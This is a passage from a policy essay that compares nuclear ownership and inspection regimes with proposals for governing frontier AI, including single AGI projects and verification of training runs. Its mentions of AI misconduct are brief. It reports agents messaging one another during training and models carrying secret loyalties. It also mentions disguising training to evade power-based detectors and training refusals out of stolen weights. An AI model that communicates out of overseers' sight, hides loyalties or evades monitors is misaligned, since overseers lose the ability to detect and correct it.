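|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining | The Authority owns or leases deposits and does all mining | The Authority has "dominion", in varying forms | States and companies mine |
| Enrichment and plutonium production | The Authority owns and runs all plants | The Authority manages all plants and owns what they make | States and companies run plants; the IAEA inspects those in countries without nuclear weapons |
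| Less dangerous reactors | Nations and companies, under licence | Nations and companies, under licence | States and companies, under inspection |
| Response to a violation | Clear warning; other nations act | Fixed penalties without a veto | The IAEA reports to the Security Council, where the veto applies |

Iraq exposed the largest gap in this system. It had joined the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly accounted for its declared material at the Tuwaitha complex. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the routine inspections did not cover.

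This looks like the failure that the consultants predicted, but lack of expertise was not the main cause. Iraq's principal method used large electromagnets, like one of the wartime plants at Oak Ridge, and specialists had long considered it obsolete. The United States had built such machines and still missed most of the programme. The IAEA's inspectors had a narrow mandate, and in practice they went to the places that Iraq had declared.

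In 1997 the IAEA widened that mandate with the Additional Protocol, which states may choose to adopt. A state that adopts it reports on its whole nuclear industry, including mines and research. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take dust samples that reveal past enrichment. South Korea brought the protocol into force in February 2004, and that August it disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000. In a country under the protocol, an undeclared enrichment plant is a violation whatever its purpose, so discovering one comes close to the clear warning that the consultants wanted ownership to provide.

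In North Korea the inspectors did catch the violation. The country let them in only in 1992 and declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in one batch, but chemical analysis pointed to several. It refused access to two suspected waste sites, and in April 1993 the IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council. A deal with the United States froze the known programme from 1994 until 2002, when North Korea expelled the inspectors. It left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had thirteen years of warning and could not agree on a response that worked. An international owner would have been no more able to stop North Korea, since the consultants admitted that their Authority could not keep a plant if the host country moved to seize it.

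Inspection has also lasted for decades without such a breach. Japan and Germany have large nuclear industries, including enrichment plants, and the IAEA has never reported that either diverted material to weapons. South Africa built six bombs outside the treaty, dismantled them and joined in 1991. Inspectors then reconstructed its production from old records. It is hard to judge how much credit inspection deserves, because Japan and Germany have American protection and might not have built bombs anyway. Inspection did, however, let their neighbours check.

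AI researchers disagree about the IAEA's record partly because they judge it by different criteria. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that critics of an "IAEA for AI" commonly point to enforcement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that most assessments credit the agency with remarkable success at building agreement on safeguards and monitoring compliance. It adds that the first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, so a modest start need not be permanent.

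### Rivalry between companies and between countries

The argument from rivalry applies to AI most clearly among states. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same problem, that a government will hesitate to restrain its own AI developers if it cannot tell whether other governments are restraining theirs.

The argument is much weaker within one country. The consultants were writing about nations with no authority above them. AI companies compete fiercely, but a government can enter their buildings, fine them and cut off their electricity. The 1946 reasoning therefore supports an international project at most, and doesn't justify merging American developers into one project.

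### Are data centers easier to find than enrichment plants?

Today a frontier data center is probably easier to find than a small enrichment plant because it draws far more power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, at about 130 megawatts. Enriching uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 units of separative work, the industry's measure of effort. A good centrifuge plant, the smaller design that the consultants feared, uses about 50 kilowatt-hours per unit. Enriching enough for one bomb over a year therefore takes an average of about 30 kilowatts, less than a supermarket uses.

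Chips are also easier to count than uranium ore. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* relied on uranium being indispensable and concentrated in a few places, but prospectors later found it in unexpected places. Advanced AI chips have to be manufactured, and only a few companies can make them. Of the 20.2 million chips produced, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for, still enough for about ten sites of 100,000 chips. The paper considers a hidden site of that size difficult to build but does not rule it out, and smaller ones are harder to detect.

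The advantage may not last. Computing performance per watt has been improving by about 1.6 times a year. If that continued, the work of the 130-megawatt site would need only about 12 megawatts after five years. A 2023 estimate counted some 500 data centers in the world above 10 megawatts, so such a site could pass for an ordinary one. Better training methods would reduce the power needed even further. A government could also supply a hidden site from its own generators, since some naval reactors produce enough electricity for a large data center. Satellite images and grid records would then matter less than informants.

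### Can anyone mark off a dangerous phase?

Inspectors can find a data center without learning what its chips are doing. An enrichment plant has a narrow range of uses, such as making fuel or bomb material, but the same AI chips can train a frontier model one day and answer a bank's customer enquiries the next. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into two tasks: checking that declared computing was what the operator claimed and complied with the rules, and checking that no large-scale computing went undeclared.

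One of their methods resembles the IAEA's audit. An operator declares its training runs and keeps records of them. Inspectors repeat selected parts on a small cluster that both sides trust, to check whether the declared code and data produce the declared result. They then add up the computation in all the declared work and compare the total with an estimate of actual computation based on power meter readings. A declared total far below the estimate suggests hidden work, much as missing plutonium suggests a hidden bomb programme.

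Power measurements can also help reveal hidden training. In training, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle of calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether a detector can find this rhythm when an operator tries to disguise training as something else. The detector catches most disguised runs within a day. The best disguise in the paper still hides about one run in seven after a day, but training with it takes 93 percent more computation to reach the same loss. Frontier training takes much longer than a day, so the operator would have to keep using the extra computation while the detector gathered more evidence.

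The evidence does not yet show that an inspectorate would work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements from only one chip model, Nvidia's H200. Another approach would have chips produce cryptographic proof of what they ran without exposing the operator's secrets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that current versions of this technology do not support jobs spread over several AI chips, while frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could evade most technical methods until research advances. They think whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could begin with little preparation, though nobody knows how well these would work against a loyal workforce.

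Even perfect detection of training would not identify which AI activities are dangerous. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to prove that a cluster ran nothing undeclared, and explicitly leaves open which work a regulator should allow. A meter that distinguished training from other work could have correctly classified the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in and raised no alarm. An "intrinsically dangerous" phase of AI would have to include some testing and internal use as well as large training runs, and its boundary would shift as methods improved. The consultants also expected their boundary to shift, but they could at least define it by the quantity and quality of a material.

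The larger difference is how long other countries would have to respond to a seizure. Under the 1946 plan they would have had a year or more, but a government that seized a data center holding a finished model could use the model at once. If the model had learned to refuse dangerous requests, engineers with the weights could train out those refusals far more easily than anyone could have removed a denaturant. Occasional visits would be too slow, so monitoring would have to be continuous. Ownership does not solve this problem either, because an international project would also need somewhere to keep its weights, and spreading copies among nations for balance would give thieves more targets.

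### Does the inspector have to be a developer?

The consultants' point about expertise seems stronger for AI than for nuclear energy. The IAEA owns no enrichment plant or power reactor. It hires people from the industry and runs laboratories to analyse samples, and this has mostly been enough, partly because knowledge of the physics of bomb material changes slowly. AI training methods can change within a year, as they did when OpenAI introduced o1.

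But developing AI doesn't guarantee understanding it, as OpenAI's staff found with their own agents' messages in July. The checks that Baker and colleagues describe require specialists in chips, networks and training code, and enough computing power to repeat parts of a run, which is far less than an agency would need to train frontier models itself. This doesn't settle whether a regulator should have its own models. The recent papers suggest that some capable people enjoy the research problem of seeing through another team's disguise, although the consultants assumed that good scientists would find policing dreary.

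### What inspection would need instead of ownership

The nuclear record and the AI research suggest that an overseer can get much of the benefit of the 1946 plan without running the dangerous activity itself. The law would have to require every operator above a certain size to declare its data centers and large training runs, so that failing to declare one would be a violation. Inspectors would also need the right to look beyond the declared sites, a right that nuclear inspectors lacked in Iraq before 1991.

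Other governments would also need a response ready. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes a series of escalating measures, modelled loosely on the IAEA's. The last is referral to an international enforcement body, which could lead to export controls and the loss of access to shared computing. Withholding chips might work better than similar pressure did on North Korea, because North Korea had its own uranium and reactor, while few countries could replace advanced chips if their suppliers refused to sell.

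An inspectorate could itself become too powerful. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can centralize information and power, especially if the device that monitors a chip can also switch it off. They recommend requiring several parties to approve any shutdown and limiting inspection to uses of thousands of chips over several months. That limit would exempt smaller developers, including a few that may be dangerous.

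The case for ownership would be stronger if continuous monitoring proved impossible at the scale of a frontier data center, or if dangerous training needed so little hardware that inspectors could no longer find it. A monopoly would also face the second problem, because it would have to find the same hidden sites to remain a monopoly.

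## How do plans for a single AGI project join oversight to a monopoly?

Since 2023, several writers have proposed that a single project, usually under government control, should build AGI or the systems that lead up to it. Most of them want this for safety. Like the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants, they would have the same body do the dangerous work and guard against the danger, but they give much less attention to inspection as an alternative. Some of their plans already include parts of an inspection system.

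### From late audits to a single laboratory

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose one highly secure facility, supported by member states, as the only place in the world where anyone may develop advanced AI. Their argument for a monopoly takes up a single paragraph:

1. Some proposals rely on evaluating a system after its developer has trained it. That is too late, because a system may improve rapidly during training.
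2. Oversight therefore has to begin before training and continue throughout it, with a way to abort a run that shows signs of dangerous capabilities. Such oversight must be centralized, tightly controlled and constant.
3. Halting unchecked progress towards AGI therefore requires a monopoly on development in a centralized facility, and a moratorium on all other advanced development.

The July 2026 incident supports the second step, since OpenAI's agents began to message one another during a training run. The third step doesn't follow from the second, because "centralized" describes the oversight in step 2 and the development in step 3, and the paper doesn't argue for the change. The missing premise is that nobody can monitor a training run constantly and stop it in time if someone else operates the facility.

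That premise may be true, but it needs evidence about access, monitoring tools and staff. It is false for some other dangerous facilities. Utilities own the commercial nuclear power plants in the US, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every plant and can order a reactor to shut down.

The consultants' argument for owning uranium mines is a better defence of the third step. An inspector who finds a large training run outside the permitted facility doesn't have to judge whether it is dangerous. But as with the mines, the ban alone would achieve that, even if MAGIC trained nothing. The laboratory adds one lawful exception to the ban. Someone still has to decide when a run there has become dangerous, and under this plan that person would work for the organization conducting the run.

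### Who enforces the ban?

In the 2023 paper, member states rather than the laboratory would enforce the laboratory's monopoly. They would order cloud-computing companies to block any training run above a set size, and would verify one another's enforcement. They would also restrict exports of advanced chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues think no new domestic monitoring would be needed, because cloud companies already track the size of training runs in the course of business.

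This is less reassuring where the cloud company is also the developer, as Google is. But if the argument is right, governments could do much more than enforce a ban. A cloud company that can block a run can also report it to a regulator when it starts and cut it off when the regulator says so. Those are two of the main powers that constant oversight requires, and governments would hold them over developers they do not own.

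A footnote in the paper describes something close to this alternative, with two compute thresholds. Above the lower one, a developer could still train models, but its government would monitor it closely and audit it regularly. Above the higher one, training would be prohibited by default. Between the two thresholds, governments would therefore have oversight without a monopoly. The authors presumably think that larger runs are too dangerous for monitoring and audits alone, in which case much depends on where the higher threshold is set.

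They suggest a limit of 10^24 operations for the moratorium, which was low even in 2023. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, gives figures for comparison in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, 20 times the limit. A year later, Meta's Llama 3 took about 40 times the limit. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is 100 times the limit, and developers who exceed it only take on duties.

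A thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would reach 10^24 operations in about 29 days, so the ban would apply to some runs too small and short for the inspections that Baker and colleagues recommended. Hausenloy and colleagues expect better methods to yield the same capability from less computation, and they would lower the limit in response. A ban originally meant for a handful of developers would then apply to more and more of them.

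The paper says that MAGIC should lower the cap, but it is unclear who that means, because the name refers to both the laboratory and the treaty regime around it. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a set of recommendations for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, removes the ambiguity by giving MAGIC nearly every role. The consortium would set and update the thresholds, enforce the cap, certify national regulators and maintain a "kill switch" for halting training or withdrawing a model from use. It would still be the only laboratory allowed above the cap, so it would decide how large its competitors' models could be.

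Miotti also proposes a tier of supervised private development below the cap. A company there would have to give a certified regulator affirmative evidence that its model kept the risk of extinction acceptably low. He adds that AI experts do not yet know how to produce such evidence. If so, this rule would stop every company in the tier even without a monopoly. It would also stop MAGIC if it applied above the cap. Miotti says that MAGIC should develop powerful systems only once its researchers and world leaders have compelling evidence of safety, but the researchers would be judging their own project.

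His timetable also introduces controls before the laboratory. One country would first impose a national compute cap, then build an emergency shutdown system and test it in regular drills. In one drill, officials would work with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. The treaty and the consortium would follow. Miotti's draft of that treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Those treaties rely on prohibitions and inspection, and neither gives an international laboratory the sole right to make the weapons.

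### A monopoly or a licence?

A later plan, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes the institution in more detail. It is modeled on Intelsat, an intergovernmental organization that began operating communications satellites in the 1960s. The founding members of "Intelsat for AGI" would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries essential to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join. Votes would be allocated by investment, and the United States would hold a narrow majority.

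The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and would own the models they made. Even if it hired several, they would not be independent developers, because the project would choose them, fund them and control the result. The project would spread its hardware more widely, with half of its computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centers.

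The project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founding member a part. MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which divides a secret so that only a large enough group can recover it. In a simple version, the secret is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each country receives one other point on the curve. Any three countries can combine their points to work out the parabola and find the secret, but two countries can't rule out any height. This would protect a stored copy of the weights, but a running model needs usable weights in its data center, so the country hosting it would still have an advantage.

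The plan is inconsistent about who else may train AI models. In its summary, members "ban all frontier training runs outside of the project". The draft treaty in the appendix lets members train models with more than 10^27 operations if the project approves and they accept oversight to verify that the model is not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. This is a licensing system rather than the development monopoly described in the summary. Under the treaty, a Japanese company might train a very large model for chemistry, which the summary seems to forbid.

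Perhaps "frontier" in the summary means only training that leads towards AGI, which would reconcile the two passages. The project would then have a monopoly on one capability, and inspectors would have to confirm that a model in someone else's data center was not acquiring it. The argument for MAGIC depends on this kind of oversight being impossible. If it can work for the largest runs outside the project, MAGIC's supporters need to explain why it could not work for a private AGI developer. They could answer that inspectors can more easily confirm that a model lacks a dangerous capability than supervise one that has it.

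The licence would also create a conflict of interest. The body that approved outside training would itself be a developer, with investors who share its profits. If it refused an application on safety grounds, the refusal could also protect its own market. The draft treaty makes the project responsible for its own enforcement and provides no separate body to hear complaints.

MacAskill wants at least a temporary monopoly mainly to gain time. If AI systems take over AI research, progress might become extremely fast, a possibility often called an intelligence explosion. A project without close rivals could pause for a few months at a time, ban some dangerous uses and develop uses with less military value sooner. It could also secure its weights more easily.

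An intelligence explosion would also undermine the treaty's main rule. Forethought gives the example that algorithmic efficiency might improve 100,000-fold within a year. Work that had required 10^27 operations would then need 10^22, which ten chips could complete in about a month at the speed assumed above. The project could lower the threshold, but no government could find every group of ten chips, so the project's monopoly would last only as long as it kept its methods secret.

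MacAskill presents the proposal as unfinished work from a line of research he does not currently plan to pursue. He worries that it could lead to more bureaucracy, worse decisions and more concentrated power than well-regulated private development. In a footnote, he says he has become more hesitant since first writing it. He now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Both changes weaken his case for a monopoly, since the extra time would be worth less.

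### Exclusion without a ban

A government can also remove rivals by limiting what they can buy. Belfield describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading AI companies, modelled partly on the programme that built the F-35 fighter. The partnership would begin with a pilot project and train larger models in stages. If that went well, it would "fold in" the remaining private and national projects. Belfield rejects a ban on private training and would instead have chip companies sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership for a specified period.

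Other developers could join the partnership, train smaller models or build on the models it released. They could also buy each generation of chips once the partnership had moved on to the next. Relying on older chips might not keep them far behind. If performance per watt continued to improve by about 1.6 times a year, two-year-old chips would need roughly 2.6 times as much electricity for the same work. A rich company could pay for that, so the partnership would also have to limit how many older chips rivals could buy.

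If it succeeded, it would have a monopoly in practice. Under the test for exclusion set out at the start, it makes little difference whether a developer can't train because the law forbids it or because nobody will sell it the chips. With a published compute threshold, a company at least knows what it may do and can challenge the threshold's application in court. A company that suppliers keep at the back of the queue may have nothing comparable to challenge.

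Oversight and use are more separate in this plan than in MAGIC. The partnership could transfer a finished model to licensed companies or public agencies in member countries, which would adapt it and serve their own customers. Belfield compares this to a central enrichment plant that supplies fuel to many power stations. A separate International AI Agency could oversee the partnership, the transfers and the licence holders. However, he expects the US government to make the final decisions inside the partnership. Allies and companies would have a right to be consulted, and they could leave.

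Belfield's best argument for joint development is that a single frontier data center might eventually cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which only giant technology companies, national governments or an alliance could pay. He ranks these three options on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. The companies come last on legitimacy, security and safety.

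The ranking leaves out a strong alternative from the same paper, which is to keep several private companies and regulate them. Belfield proposes domestic regulation of frontier AI, an international inspectorate, and an agreement to deny advanced chips to countries without certified regulation. These measures are meant to correct some of the weaknesses he counts against private companies. For instance, he thinks companies are unlikely to reach the highest levels of security unless the government requires and helps all of them to do so. That is at least as good a reason to mandate security at several companies as it is to merge them. Belfield acknowledges that the partnership would concentrate power further, from "perhaps four projects to perhaps one", and he doesn't claim to have settled the question.

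### A Manhattan Project with no named overseer

The best-known American proposal is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which called in November 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Safety played no part in it. The commission, which advises Congress, defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human abilities in every cognitive field and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It asked Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give items that the programme needed a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before all others.

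The recommendation names nobody to oversee the programme and sets no condition under which it should stop. Despite its name, it does not create a legal monopoly, because several companies could win contracts and the others could continue on their own. But a DX rating might have much the same effect as Belfield's chip sales if the programme ordered enough chips and electrical equipment to leave other developers waiting.

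Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, said in an interview for Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the reason for the programme was that he thought it critical for the United States to be the first mover. He expected the work to go through contracts with AI companies, though the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". Being first is a reason to spend money and move quickly, but not to put development and oversight in the same hands, and the commission does not claim otherwise in its recommendation.

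The original Manhattan Project is a poor model for outside scrutiny. As Belfield recounts, the wartime government kept part of the project's funding secret from Congress and even the Vice President. It also gave the project's head, Leslie Groves, top priority for critical materials, much as a DX rating would today. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests some protections for a government-led project, such as reports triggered by dangerous capabilities, emergency channels and formal ways for staff to dissent. It also recommends that the project remain able to turn away from rapid AGI development if the evidence suggests it cannot be done safely. Congress would have to write that permission into the programme, because an instruction to race implies continuing rapid development.

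### Rules first, laboratory later

*A Narrow Path*, a plan published in 2024, separates prohibiting AI from building it into different phases. Countries would first adopt laws and create institutions to prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep rivalry between states from undermining those controls. The emphasis would shift to the science and engineering needed for transformative AI under human control only in the last phase. The plan also includes an international laboratory called GUARD, but the national prohibitions would come first and would not depend on it.

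This order shows that a country can ban a technology before deciding who should build it later. It is less clear how separate oversight and development would remain. If the laboratory eventually received an exclusive right to work above the limits, someone other than its director should decide when it could proceed. One reader of the *A Narrow Path* announcement saw the plan as a variant of the Manhattan Project idea with a ban on competitors, and suggested that GUARD could sell shares and subscriptions to make it more attractive to industry. That would give the laboratory a financial interest in keeping the ban after the danger had passed.

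A regime that regulates AI without building it can still impose strict rules. The first phase includes a restriction on AI systems that improve other AI systems. It applies only to "found systems", which developers obtain through mathematical optimization instead of writing by hand. This limit was intended to leave most ordinary software alone, but a commenter replied that the definition covers nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT. Another argued that regulators who monitor large data centers cannot easily stop people from finding better algorithms. The regime could therefore burden many developers and still miss some of the progress it was meant to prevent.

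The plan argues that countries should coordinate because a response that one country imposes on the others has dangers. That is a good reason for shared rules. A shared laboratory might help maintain those rules, but creating one is a further step.

Governments can also pool development without excluding other developers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that a group of countries it calls "AI bridge powers" build frontier models together. The partnership is meant to protect their sovereignty and competitiveness while the United States controls about 75 percent of global AI computing capacity. Unlike MAGIC, which would leave only one frontier developer, the partnership would add one to those that already exist.

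The table compares the plans by what each would concentrate.

| Plan | Development | Deployment and use | Rule-setting authority | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, in Hausenloy and colleagues | One laboratory above 10^24 operations; all others excluded | Narrow AI stays open; member states may deploy MAGIC's systems once they are safe | Member states, acting through cloud companies and export controls | Shared among member states |
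| MAGIC, in Miotti | One laboratory above the cap; companies below it | The kill switch can withdraw a model | MAGIC sets the thresholds and certifies national regulators | Distributed globally |
| Intelsat for AGI, in Forethought | The project's contractors; in the draft treaty, others with approval | The project decides when to release a model and who may buy access | The project, through its members' votes | Investors, with a share for cooperative outsiders |
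| Allied partnership, in Belfield | One project, if it gets the best chips | Licensed organizations in member countries | Governments, with a separate inspectorate possible | Members and companies, on agreed terms |
| *A Narrow Path* | No superintelligence for 20 years; an international laboratory | Emergency shutdowns | Individual countries, then international institutions | Left mainly to the last phase |
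| Manhattan Project call, from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Government contractors, with priority over other buyers; nobody banned | Not specified | No overseer named | American leadership; otherwise not specified |

### Which reasons require a joint body?

The strongest safety argument for a single laboratory is that it would have no competitors. Hausenloy and colleagues describe a "safety tax", meaning that a safer system may be less capable or less attractive to customers, so a company that builds one may lose business to a company that doesn't. A monopolist could spend years on designs that people can understand and control without that risk. MAGIC would first try to match the abilities of existing models with provably safe systems, and would move on only if it succeeded.

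A rule that binds every competitor also removes the advantage of being careless. The paper's own precedents work this way. Governments restricted leaded petrol, and unleaded petrol improved until it outperformed leaded petrol. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and industry adopted substitutes. Governments did not reserve production for one organization in either case.

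Regulators could require unleaded petrol because somebody knew how to make it, but nobody yet knows how to make a provably safe AGI, which limits the comparison. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they have little empirical evidence for their safer designs. That may be a reason to stop large training runs while researchers look for a provably safe design, and to pay for the research, but it does not show that the researchers should all work for one laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues say that diverse research groups would probably make faster progress, and they would accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction.

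A joint laboratory also has a diplomatic advantage over a ban, because it offers countries something in return for giving up a valuable technology. The MAGIC paper predicts early results such as medical discoveries, which the laboratory could share at almost no extra cost. A country with no chance of building AGI alone may prefer that offer to inspection by foreigners. This advantage supports a shared project that members help to run and benefit from. Whether that project must also be the only one depends on whether members would accept regulated private developers, which the paper does not examine.

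Cost also explains why countries might build AGI together, but not why they should stop others from building it. CERN, the European physics laboratory that both the MAGIC paper and Belfield cite, exists partly because particle accelerators became too expensive for small countries. It has no power to stop anyone else from building one.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if the first project to build AGI quickly reaches superintelligence, it might gain enough power over everyone else to become a world government in practice. It argues that this possibility makes it more desirable for several democratic governments to run the project under a temporary agreement that they later renegotiate, though it doesn't claim that this arrangement would be best overall. The argument is about who should control a project that might come to dominate the world, and it isn't a reason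 to help one do so by banning the others.

According to the same note, a private company is the least likely kind of developer to become a world government, because its own government starts with far more power, can monitor it, and can take it over if necessary. Nobody has that authority over a project run by governments. Other countries might threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment, but those threats weaken as more countries, and more of the chip supply chain, join the project. Forethought then relies on the member governments to restrain one another, so the governments overseeing the project would also own it.

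## Would a single project make AI safer?

Suppose inspectors could already enforce binding rules on training, internal use and security at every frontier developer. A development monopoly would then be worth having only if it made AI safer than those rules could. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers how merging Western AGI projects, most of them American, would affect racing, the security of model weights and the concentration of power.

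Their best guess is that merging the projects would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate too much power. They are very unsure of this, but they think no one should be very confident that centralizing would be good. They also think the number of projects matters much less than how well the government designs and oversees them.

### Racing at home and with China

Companies that compete to build AGI have a reason to spend less time on safety. A single project would have no domestic competitors, but Hadshar and Davidson expect this to help less than it seems. Teams inside the project might race one another, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition can also make companies safer, because they look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and try to win customers who want a reliable product. Sceptics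 reply that companies have shared little safety research of commercial value, since sharing it would help their competitors.

Binding rules would set a minimum for every company, but companies could still race wherever regulators had not written a rule or could not check compliance. A monopoly therefore keeps some advantage at home, but that advantage shrinks as the rules improve.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A project that pooled all American computing power might move faster and extend its lead, which would let it slow down later without falling behind. But China might respond by merging its own projects or by trying to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Bureaucracy might also slow the American project, and a single project might have fewer independent ideas. If the government had created the project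 to win the race, as the call for an American Manhattan Project proposed, the project's leaders might find it politically harder to pause, even with a larger lead.

Hadshar and Davidson guess that the race with China would probably intensify, but they could be wrong if China lacked the chips to respond or the American merger went unusually smoothly.

### One target or several

When several companies develop AI, a thief has several security systems to try. If a thief had a one-in-three chance of succeeding against each of three companies, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 70 percent. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, more money to defend them with, and probably the government's best security experts.

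A single project would also be a more valuable target. Foreign governments might attack it harder and earlier, before its defences were ready. If it grew much larger than the companies it replaced, it might have more employees and buildings to protect than all of them combined. Hadshar and Davidson think its model weights would be harder to steal but can't tell whether theft would become less likely. They expect the extra security to work better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill for a difficult attack and would have a stronger motive to attempt one.

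A government could help several companies with security and require all of them to meet a high standard. This would improve security most at the weakest company, but it would not reduce the number of targets. If the government can secure only one project well enough against a foreign intelligence service, the case for a monopoly is much stronger. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why it couldn't secure several, though they say they are not experts.

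### Power over everyone else

A monopoly would eliminate rival developers, who are best placed to expose its misconduct. For example, a developer might train a model with a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Rivals have the skill to look for secret loyalties and a commercial reason to announce any they find. Without them, outsiders would depend on the project's own staff or on a regulator with comparable expertise.

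Outsiders would also have weaker AI, because a single project could keep its best models for itself without losing customers to competitors. The project would be closer to the government than any of several companies would be. Hadshar and Davidson think all this would make a coup easier, perhaps one that led to a permanent dictatorship.

Regulated competition has these dangers too, since several companies could collude and one government could pressure all of them. But a President who wanted to misuse AI would need more people to cooperate, and any company that refused would still have capable systems. Hadshar and Davidson suggest exploring an arrangement that keeps several developers but requires each to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. This would centralize the power to block training runs while leaving several developers able to carry them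 out.

The weight to give the danger of a coup depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. The two authors put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates, and they have not modelled the trade-off between the two dangers. Someone who thinks the risk is 50 percent might accept a lot of concentrated power to reduce it, but would still have to show that a monopoly reduces it more than regulation would.

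### Each project as another gamble

One argument for a monopoly needs no racing at all. It treats every AGI project as a separate gamble. Let *p* be the chance that a project builds a system that causes a catastrophe. If there are *n* projects and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each project has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, five projects together have about a 23 percent chance. The argument also assumes that attack is easier than defence, so that good AI systems could not reliably stop a bad one. In that case, a careful company would help little by building a safe system three months before a careless company built a dangerous one.

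Assuming that projects fail independently may overstate the risk of having five of them. Companies that use similar methods would tend to make the same mistakes, and if they all shared one fatal flaw, five would be no more dangerous than one. The number of organizations is also a poor measure of how many gambles are taken. A monopoly that trains five increasingly capable models takes five gambles, and a regulator could limit several companies to five training runs in total.

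Even so, the formula shows a disadvantage of having more developers. To keep the total risk at 5 percent with five independent projects, a regulator would have to hold each one to about 1 percent. Nobody can currently measure such risks well enough to tell 1 percent from 5.

More projects also mean more chances that somebody finds a reliable way to align AI. Suppose a single project would have a two-in-five chance of finding one, while two out of five separate companies would succeed. Those two could prove that safe development is possible, and perhaps use their systems to examine other companies' models. They might not want to give a valuable method to competitors, but a regulator could stop the other three until they adopted it or found their own. This would work only if the other three had not yet built anything that could do irreversible damage, so the case for several projects is stronger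 now than it would be once systems far exceed human ability.

Some supporters of the gambling argument reply that regulation this strict is itself a form of centralization, because one body would decide who may train which models. Such regulation would centralize the authority to set rules, but several companies would still develop AI, and the gambling argument supports strict licensing as much as it supports a monopoly.

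### Slower, or faster and then slower?

Some people favour a monopoly because they expect it to be inefficient. They think a single bureaucratic project would try fewer ideas, which might slow AI progress enormously. They cite nuclear fusion, where they say progress stalled after one faction's reactor design won most of the funding. Others think fusion was simply hard until engineers had better magnets and materials. The Manhattan Project is weak evidence against the claim that centralization slows progress, since almost nobody in the West had been working on a bomb before it.

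If the aim is to slow AI progress, limiting everyone's training would do so more predictably than relying on a single project to be inefficient. An inefficient project would probably do its safety research slowly too, and its managers could not make it efficient once the danger had passed.

This argument also conflicts with MacAskill's case for a temporary monopoly as a way to gain time, since a slow project would have no lead to use for a pause. His case is strong when the alternative is unregulated competition. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If it pauses alone, it loses first place after two months, whereas a monopoly with the same lead over China could pause for nine months.

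But both American companies could also pause for nine months if the law stopped both of them. Once binding rules exist, a monopoly adds only the extra lead that pooled computing power might bring, minus any time lost to the merger. It may also be able to stop sooner, because its leaders would see the warning signs themselves, while a regulator would first have to learn of them. In an intelligence explosion that lasted only weeks, stopping sooner could matter a great deal, if the leaders wanted to stop.

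### Can a board restrain a monopoly?

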